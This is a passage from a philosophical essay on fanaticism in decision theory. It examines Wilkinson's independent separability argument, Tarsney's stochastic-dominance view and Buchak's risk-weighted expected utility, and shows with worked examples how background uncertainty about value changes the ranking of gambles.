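The sweetened prospect is better than the original by dominance, and the original and swapped prospects are equally good because they have the same chances of the same outcomes. So the sweetened prospect is better than the swapped one. But it is not better given heads, when it offers the hike and sticker and the swapped prospect offers the show, or given tails, when it offers the show and the swapped prospect offers the hike. Negative reflection then implies that it is not better overall. Russell prefers to deny that outcomes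 can be incomparable in this way, but many philosophers accept that they can, and for them this conflict is a second reason to reject the argument.

### Independent separability

In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson reaches the same conclusion without using negative reflection or requiring the agent to imagine doing any research. The new premise is *independent separability*, which says that adding a background B independent of two prospects never changes which is better. So if R + B dominates S + B, and B is independent of both R and S, then R is better than S.

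This principle avoids the earlier contradictions because they all depend on correlated lotteries. If Saturn had its own coin and button, for example, both choices on Jupiter would give the same chances of every total. When the background is independent, the chances of each total depend only on the chances of each part. So two prospects that give the same chances still do once the background is added, and a prospect that dominates another still dominates it.

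Wilkinson still has to explain why anyone should accept independent separability after rejecting the full principle. One answer is that the intuition about Egypt is strong but dominance and transitivity are stronger, so a theory should respect the intuition as far as those two principles allow. The same answer could defend almost any restriction that restores consistency, including simple separability, so Wilkinson looks for something more specific.

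Wilkinson tries and abandons two other justifications. The first appeals to attitudes to risk. Someone who will get 1 unit of value if a fair coin lands heads might reasonably care whether a possible second unit comes on heads, which gives 2 or nothing, or on tails, which guarantees 1. Independent backgrounds don't double or hedge a bet in this way. But independent separability and dominance together rule out almost all risk aversion, so it makes little sense to defend independent separability by appealing to risk aversion.

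The other abandoned justification is a version of the *sure-thing principle* for infinitely many events, which says that if X is at least as good as Y given each possible event, and better given some of them, then X is better overall. Together with background independence, this implies independent separability, because an independent background only adds a constant to both options once its value is known. But the principle also contradicts fanaticism. Two St Petersburg lotteries with the same prizes and separate coins are equally good by dominance, yet the second is better given any finite prize from the first, and vice versa, so the principle ranks each above the other.

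Wilkinson therefore proposes a weaker principle, the *Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle*. It says that X is better than Y overall if X is better whichever event occurs, provided that the comparison is the same in each event apart from a constant added to every outcome of both prospects. The principle applies to the Indus Valley case because each possible value of B leaves the agent comparing R with S, with that value added to both. It does not apply to the St Petersburg case, because learning what one lottery paid replaces that lottery with a fixed number but leaves the other lottery as it was. The agent then compares the same lottery with 4 if the first one paid 4, and with 8 if it paid 8.

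Wilkinson accepts this principle without the stronger one because a constant shift preserves all the differences in value between outcomes, and these differences may be more fundamental than the values themselves. This distinction is real and does more than exclude the cases that cause trouble. But it will not persuade anyone who thinks that the amount of value already in the world affects how much risk is worth taking.

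### What the repair requires

Wilkinson believes that independent separability, dominance and fanaticism are compatible but does not prove it. A short construction, which is not in Wilkinson's paper, confirms it for outcomes with numerical total values, provided that some prospects can be left unranked. In this construction, X is at least as good as Y if, for some independent background Z, X + Z either dominates Y + Z or has the same chance of yielding each total as Y + Z does.

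This ranking is transitive. If X is at least as good as Y when Z₁ is added to both, and Y is at least as good as W when Z₂ is added to both, then X is at least as good as W when independent copies of Z₁ and Z₂ are both added, because adding an independent background preserves dominance. The ranking satisfies independent separability because any background added to both options can be treated as part of Z. It is fanatical because, for a large enough prize, R dominates S when a wide Laplace background is added to both. No other background can reverse this, since adding the two backgrounds together would make each option dominate the other. The ranking does not compare one life for certain with an even chance of two lives or none, because they have the same average and no background makes either dominate. The construction does not settle whether a theory that ranks every pair of prospects could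 also satisfy the three principles.

The premises are consistent, but they are not easy to accept. A known background is independent of everything, so independent separability includes background independence, which many theories with bounded utility already reject. Suppose *n* lives have utility *n*/(*n* + 1). One life for certain, worth 0.5, is better than an even chance of three lives or none, worth 0.375. If ten distant lives are also known to exist, the gamble becomes better, by about 0.919 to 0.917. Defenders of this theory have to answer the original Egyptology objection, but the new argument gives them no further reason to abandon it, because it starts from a premise the theory denies.

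Background independence is not enough for fanaticism either. Russell's theory with utility −2⁻ⁿ satisfies independent separability too, since an independent background multiplies the expected utility of both options by the same positive number. The theory avoids fanaticism because it has no bad lives, and so no background with a long tail of bad outcomes. The two-galaxy model also satisfies independent separability and avoids the argument by rejecting Compensation.

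Independent separability is also much stronger than an argument for fanaticism needs. Wilkinson acknowledges that, together with dominance, it implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory. Suppose one policy would save 1,000 lives for certain and another has an even chance of saving 2,001. The second saves half a life more on average, so the two principles imply that it is better. Many people would choose the first, which gives them a reason to doubt independent separability that doesn't depend on opposing fanaticism, since neither policy involves tiny probabilities.

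Some fanatics rely on other principles. Goodsell's (2023) dissertation, *Unbounded Utility*, develops theories on which any chance, however small, is worth sacrificing one's life for if the outcome is important enough. Goodsell finds a lot to like in full separability, which the dissertation calls Addition Invariance. For example, it implies the ordinary sure-thing principle and the principle that adding a constant to every outcome of two prospects leaves their ranking unchanged. But Goodsell decides against it because it conflicts with stochastic dominance. The principle about adding constants can be kept without Addition Invariance.

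Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives another argument, which uses no background. A rescue boat can head for a small island with one person on it, which it is certain to reach, or a large island with four people, which it has a one-in-three chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. Each person has a 3/15 chance of rescue if the boat heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if it heads for the large one, so the large island is better for everyone. If it doesn't matter who is saved, the large island is still better when everyone's location is known. The same reasoning works however small the chance of reaching the large island is, if enough people are on it. Like Goodsell's Anteriority, the argument moves from each person's chances to what is best overall. Kowalczyk acknowledges that cases with infinitely many possible people cause problems for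 it.

### Leaving fanatical gambles unranked

One can also reject fanaticism without saying that the sure option is better. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that an option is permissible unless some available alternative stochastically dominates it. Without any background, an agent may choose either S or R, however large R's prize, but with a wide enough background, R dominates S and the agent must choose R.

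No prize makes the gamble compulsory if its probability of success is below a threshold, which is roughly the size of the sure good divided by the interquartile range of the background (the width of its middle half). If the sure option saves 10 lives and the interquartile range is a billion lives, the threshold is around one in 100 million. Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the total value in the universe is very wide and has heavy tails, partly because nobody knows how large the universe is. If so, many gambles that look fanatical are compulsory, but one with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of success may still be optional.

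This theory violates independent separability, because R and S are unranked on their own but R is better once the background is added. Uncertainty about the Indus Valley can therefore still make a gamble compulsory. Research has a milder effect than in Wilkinson's argument, because learning the value of B can remove the reason to prefer R but never makes S the better option. Russell calls this rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", since the theory does not count the gamble as worse than the sure good.

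*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) gives a later argument that explains why someone might want to stop there. Most real choices are between a sure improvement and a slightly higher probability of a huge good that may already have a substantial chance of happening. Voting, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, while staying at home gives the voter a free hour whoever wins. People who dislike fanaticism tend to think that in such cases, too, a small enough shift in probability is not worth a sure improvement, however much is at stake. Tarsney proves that a general requirement to prefer the sure improvement conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not form a cycle, they should respect a minimal form of dominance, and for any outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible. To argue from this result for even a weak form of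 fanaticism, Tarsney has to assume that preferences are transitive and rank every pair of prospects. An agent who leaves some prospects unranked can therefore reject both the requirement to take such gambles and the requirement to refuse them.

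## Risk-averse theories and background value

Wilkinson's premises leave almost no room for risk aversion, so anyone who thinks risk aversion is reasonable has a motive to reject them. The two main ways to be risk averse lead to different replies. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who would both prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would value the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 for sure than risk getting nothing.

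Expected utility theory ranks gambles by their average utility, so it can represent Alice and Bob only with a curved utility function, on which the second $50 adds less utility than the first. That is accurate for Alice, but Bob values each extra dollar equally and cares about how a gamble's possible results are spread out. Buchak therefore represents his attitude with a separate function for risk.

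### Curved utility and tiny risks of disaster

Russell's function, which gives *n* lives a utility of −2⁻ⁿ, is a moral counterpart of Alice's attitude to money. It satisfies background independence and avoids fanaticism as long as there are no bad lives, which count as negative numbers of lives.

On this function, one life for certain is better than an even chance of two lives or none. If we subtract one life from every outcome, background independence implies that a neutral outcome is better than an even chance of one good life or one bad life. We can keep subtracting lives, so the curve must keep getting steeper as outcomes get worse, and utility falls without limit. Ten bad lives for certain, with utility −1,024, are then better than a one-in-a-million chance of 30 bad lives, with expected utility of about −1,075, even though that gamble produces only 0.00003 bad lives on average. The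 numbers are less extreme on a gentler curve. If we replace 2 with 1.001, a one-in-a-million chance of 9,220 bad lives is worse than ten bad lives for certain, whereas on expected value theory the gamble would have to involve more than ten million.

No other curve solves the problem. If someone maximises expected utility, and adding a life to every outcome never changes how they rank gambles, then each additional life must add a fixed multiple of the utility that the previous one added. Utility has no lower limit if that multiple is below 1, no upper limit if it is above 1, and neither limit if it is exactly 1.

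Russell's Theorem 7 extends this result beyond expected utility theory. It uses a finite *sure-thing principle*, which says that if two prospects are equally good given that some event does not happen, the first is at least as good as the second overall exactly when it is at least as good given that the event happens. Unlike the version for infinitely many events, this principle is consistent with fanaticism. Theorem 7 combines it with background independence, Compensation in both directions, and the principle that prospects with the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good. It also assumes that a fair coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one is always good, bad or neutral. Together, these assumptions imply either fanaticism about goods or *negative fanaticism*, the view that for any certain loss and any probability above zero, risking some larger loss at that probability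 is worse than the certain loss.

A critic can avoid the conclusion by denying any of these premises. Tarsney's theory leaves some coin tosses between good and bad outcomes unranked. A utility function with both a ceiling and a floor violates background independence, which brings back the original Egyptology objection about known facts. Buchak's theory violates the sure-thing principle.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

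Buchak's theory, set out in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, starts with a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it. If the outcomes from worst to best are *x*₁, *x*₂, ..., *x*ₙ, the value of the gamble is

u(*x*₁) + r(*p*₂)[u(*x*₂) − u(*x*₁)] + r(*p*₃)[u(*x*₃) − u(*x*₂)] + ... + r(*p*ₙ)[u(*x*ₙ) − u(*x*ₙ₋₁)],

where u is utility and *p*ᵢ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*ᵢ. The risk function r turns each of these probabilities into a weight. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases. If r(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that the weight of an outcome depends on the probability of getting something strictly better as well as on its own probability.

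Buchak often uses r(*p*) = *p*² as an example of a risk-averse function. Under it, raising the chance of a good from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.19 to its weight, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01. If Bob's utility equals the dollars he receives, the coin toss for $100 is worth $25 to him. With this function, the value of a gamble is the average of the worse result from two independent plays. Two tosses both pay $100 a quarter of the time, so the average is $25.

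Now let utility be the number of lives saved. With r(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-million chance gets a weight of one in 10¹², so a gamble with that chance of success is better than saving one life for certain if its prize is more than 10¹² lives. Risk weighting makes the required prize a million times larger, but still finite. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a large enough finite prize exists for any risk function that gives every positive probability a positive weight, as long as utility has no upper bound. For losses, risk aversion makes fanaticism worse. With the same risk function, a one-in-a-million risk of losing about 500,000 lives is as bad as losing one life for certain, while on expected value theory the possible loss would have to be a million lives.

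To avoid fanaticism about goods, the theory needs a ceiling on utility or a risk function that gives some positive probabilities no weight. A ceiling can lead to extreme caution even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that the utility of 10¹⁰ years of happy life is close to the ceiling. A coin toss between 10¹⁰ happy years and one hour of misery is then better than a toss between 10⁸⁰ happy years and two hours of misery. Adding a risk-seeking function could reverse this ranking, but it would make the theory too risk-seeking in ordinary cases.

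If the risk function gives no weight to chances below one in a million, a free one-in-ten-million chance of saving a billion lives is no better than nothing, which violates stochastic dominance. Beckstead and Thomas consider giving such chances infinitesimal weight, so that they only break ties. This satisfies dominance, but saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is then never better than saving one life with a probability just above it. The theory still accepts long shots just above the threshold if the prize is large enough.

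Risk weighting alone is therefore not a way to deny fanaticism, but it does give a reason to reject the separability principles that the Egyptology argument uses. In the eleven-lives case, with r(*p*) = *p*², saving one life for certain is worth 1, and a one-in-ten chance of saving eleven is worth 0.11. With the background of distant lives, the gamble is worth 4.22 and the safe option 4.12. The theory must satisfy dominance here because its risk function is strictly increasing, but this does not imply that the gamble is better without the background.

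### A distant coin toss

The theory's verdicts can also vary with the background when the background is independent of the gamble. In a simple case, which is not one of Buchak's, option S saves one life for certain, and option R has an even chance of saving three lives or none. Utility is the number of lives, and r(*p*) = *p*². The table shows how different backgrounds affect the two options.

| Background | Value of S plus background | Value of R plus background |
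|---|---|---|
| No lives | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 lives for certain | 4 | 3.75 |
| 3 lives if a separate coin lands heads | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 lives exactly when R fails | 1.75 | 3 |
| 3 lives exactly when R succeeds | 1.75 | 1.5 |

A known background does not change the ranking, because adding three lives to every outcome adds 3 to both values. But with the separate coin toss, R is better. Under R, the total is 0 lives with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/2 and 6 with probability 1/4, so its value is (3/4)² × 3 + (1/4)² × 3 = 1.875. Under S, the total is 1 or 4 with equal probability, so its value is 1 + (1/2)² × 3 = 1.75.

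The coin toss helps R because the distant region already has an even chance of containing three lives. R raises the chance of at least three lives in total from 1/2 to 3/4, and the theory gives this increase more weight than an increase from 0 to 1/4. R also creates a 1/4 chance of six lives. Together, these changes are worth 1.125, while S always adds 1. The verdict does not depend on stochastic dominance, since S guarantees at least one life and R does not.

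This violates independent separability. It also violates negative reflection, because R is better before anyone knows how the distant coin landed, yet S would be better whichever way it landed. Wilkinson's same-but-shifted principle fails too, since learning the result would leave the same choice with either 0 or 3 added to every outcome.

The reversal can make free information harmful. Suppose an agent can find out how the distant coin landed before choosing. The agent knows that, after finding out, S will be the better choice. Finding out first is therefore worth 1.75, while choosing R immediately is worth 1.875. The agent should be willing to give up to an eighth of a life's worth of value to avoid finding out.

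Russell notes that dropping the sure-thing principle allows regret and harmful information even in simple cases like this, and cites R. A. Briggs's 2015 paper on the drawbacks of abandoning it. An expected value theorist who accepts fanaticism also violates reflection, but only for questions with infinitely many possible answers, whereas Buchak's theory can violate it with a single coin toss. If utility is unbounded, Buchak's theory is also fanatical, and Russell's infinite cases apply to it as well.

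### Hedging and insurance

Buchak defends risk weighting in general by arguing that two people can agree about how good and how likely each outcome is, yet reasonably use different strategies for getting what they value. One might prioritise a good minimum, and the other the chance of something much better. The minimum is a feature of the whole gamble. If someone cares about the total value of the world, the relevant minimum is the worst total, which depends on background value.

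In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) applies this idea to donations. Suppose each $100 given to either of two charities does 1 or 2 units of good, with equal probability. A donor has $200. With r(*p*) = *p*², giving everything to one charity is worth 2.5. Splitting the money is worth 2.625 if the charities' results are independent, and 3 if one does well exactly when the other does badly. A donor who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer splitting the money.

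These calculations assume that everything else is certain. If it is not, splitting the money may no longer be the safer option. In one of Buchak's examples, one charity's vitamins work against a disease that may be present, and the other's help people who are already healthy. A risk-averse donor may give everything to the first, as insurance against the disease. If other people have given much more to one charity, the donor may give everything to the other, to reduce the group's overall risk. Buchak thus accepts that things a donor cannot change can affect where the money should go.

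This is a good reply to the eleven-lives argument, where R works like insurance against an empty distant region. R also works like insurance in the fourth row of the coin-toss table, where it guarantees a total of three lives. In the last row, R doubles the bet, so the total is six lives or none. Someone who cares about the worst possible total has a reason to treat the two rows differently, even though R has the same chance of success in both.

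The reply is weaker when the background is independent. Spreading money across independent charities reduces risk because each charity gets less of it. Adding R to a distant, independent coin toss does not protect anyone against a bad result of that toss. It increases the spread of possible totals, which are 0, 3 and 6 with R and 1 and 4 with S. R becomes better because the total was already uncertain, and the theory gives less weight to S's guarantee of one life than to R's improvements on an uncertain total.

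The two cases also differ in what the agent could learn. When R is insurance, finding three lives in the distant region shows that R will fail, which supports S, and finding none shows that R will succeed, which supports R. It therefore makes sense that the agent's choice before finding out depends on how the possibilities are related. When the background is independent, both discoveries support S. A defender of the theory can still say that a preference about the whole prospect need not match preferences about its parts. This reply is consistent, but it restates the feature that Wilkinson finds absurd without explaining why it is reasonable in this case.

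### When everything is uncertain

A related problem affects the main evidence for Buchak's theory, a pair of choices the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer A to B in the table below, because A guarantees $1 million. Most also prefer C to D, because both will probably pay nothing and C has a larger prize. No assignment of utilities to the three amounts makes both preferences maximise expected utility. Buchak's theory allows both, for example with r(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

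Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, object that $1 million is not a certain outcome, because illness, bad luck or a stock market crash could still ruin a millionaire's life. They represent this uncertainty as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each utility. This is the same as adding an independent background to every gamble.

| Gamble | Value with certain outcomes | Value with uncertainty about the rest of life |
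|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 0.887 |
| B: 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | 0.990 | 0.900 |
| C: 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.020 | −0.073 |
| D: 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.012 | −0.079 |

B is now better than A, so the usual pattern disappears. This happens even though the added uncertainty is small enough that gaining $1 million raises utility by five standard deviations. Thoma and Weisberg tried other risk functions of the form r(*p*) = *pˣ* and found none that restored both preferences at this level of uncertainty. With a standard deviation of 0.1, values of *x* from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do restore them, but they consider so little uncertainty implausible.

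Buchak (2017) gives two answers in *Replies to Commentators*. First, money changes the shape of the uncertainty about how well a life will go. A millionaire's life will probably go well and has a small chance of going badly, while someone without the money has a small chance of an unusually good life. With suitably lopsided distributions and a lower utility for $5 million, the usual preferences return. Second, people are supposed to take a thought experiment's outcomes at face value, so those who prefer A are right to treat the $1 million as certain. If they faced the more complicated choice, their reason for preferring A would not apply.

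Neither answer helps much against Wilkinson's argument. Choosing R or S does not change the shape of our uncertainty about the Indus Valley, and that uncertainty is an explicit part of the thought experiment. The second answer suggests that a follower of Buchak should accept the reversal, because they preferred S for its certainty and the total value is no longer certain.

Taking background value into account has large practical effects. Without it, if r(*p*) = *p*², a one-in-a-thousand gamble must save more than a million lives to be better than saving one for certain. With a Laplace background of scale 2,000, the gamble dominates the certain option at 1,386 lives. Buchak acknowledges Tarsney's general result and accepts that with a wide enough background even a risk-averse donor should give everything to the charity with the higher expected value.

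Buchak also points out that the background may be less uncertain if a donor focuses on one cause or place, and matters less if many people act together on a large scale. The second point is right, but few individual choices are on that scale. The first point requires a reason to ignore the rest of the world. Someone who cares about total value and accepts Buchak's theory cannot use separability as that reason.

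### Risk aversion about one's own difference

A donor could ignore the background by being risk averse about the difference their own choice makes, instead of about the total value. Buchak mentions this as one reason why people might split even small donations. In the coin-toss case, the reversal disappears because S makes a difference worth 1 and R a difference worth 0.75, whatever happens in the distant region.

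Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this attitude conflicts with benevolence, which they understand as wanting the world to be better. The following example is one of theirs, with a particular bonus filled in.

| | Total on heads | Total on tails | Difference on heads | Difference on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | – | – |
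| Option A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Option B | 10 | 24 | 0 | 24 |

With r(*p*) = *p*², the difference A makes is worth 10 and the difference B makes is worth only 6. But both options have an even chance of leaving the total at 10, and otherwise A leaves it at 20 and B at 24. B therefore stochastically dominates A. Someone who is risk averse about the total prefers B, valuing it at 13.5 and A at 12.5.

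The attitude can also lead a group to do less good. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to a tenth of a life. Each risky project saves four lives or none, and exactly one of the two will succeed. Rio and Renzo each value the difference made by the safe project at 1.9 and by the risky one at 1, so both choose the safe project and together they do 3.8 lives' worth of good. If both had chosen their risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain.

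Caring about the total lets Rio take Renzo's gamble into account. When Rio expects Renzo to choose the risky project, the total is worth 4 if Rio does the same and 2.9 if Rio plays safe. They still have to coordinate, because each would rather play safe if the other did. But sensitivity to background value is useful here, where the background is another person's gamble and its result is tied to Rio's own, even though it looked absurd in the case of the distant coin toss.

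Greaves and colleagues do not claim that it is always wrong to care about making a difference, since people may have other moral reasons or want their lives to be meaningful. But with r(*p*) = *p*² and unbounded utility, this kind of risk aversion also leads to fanaticism.
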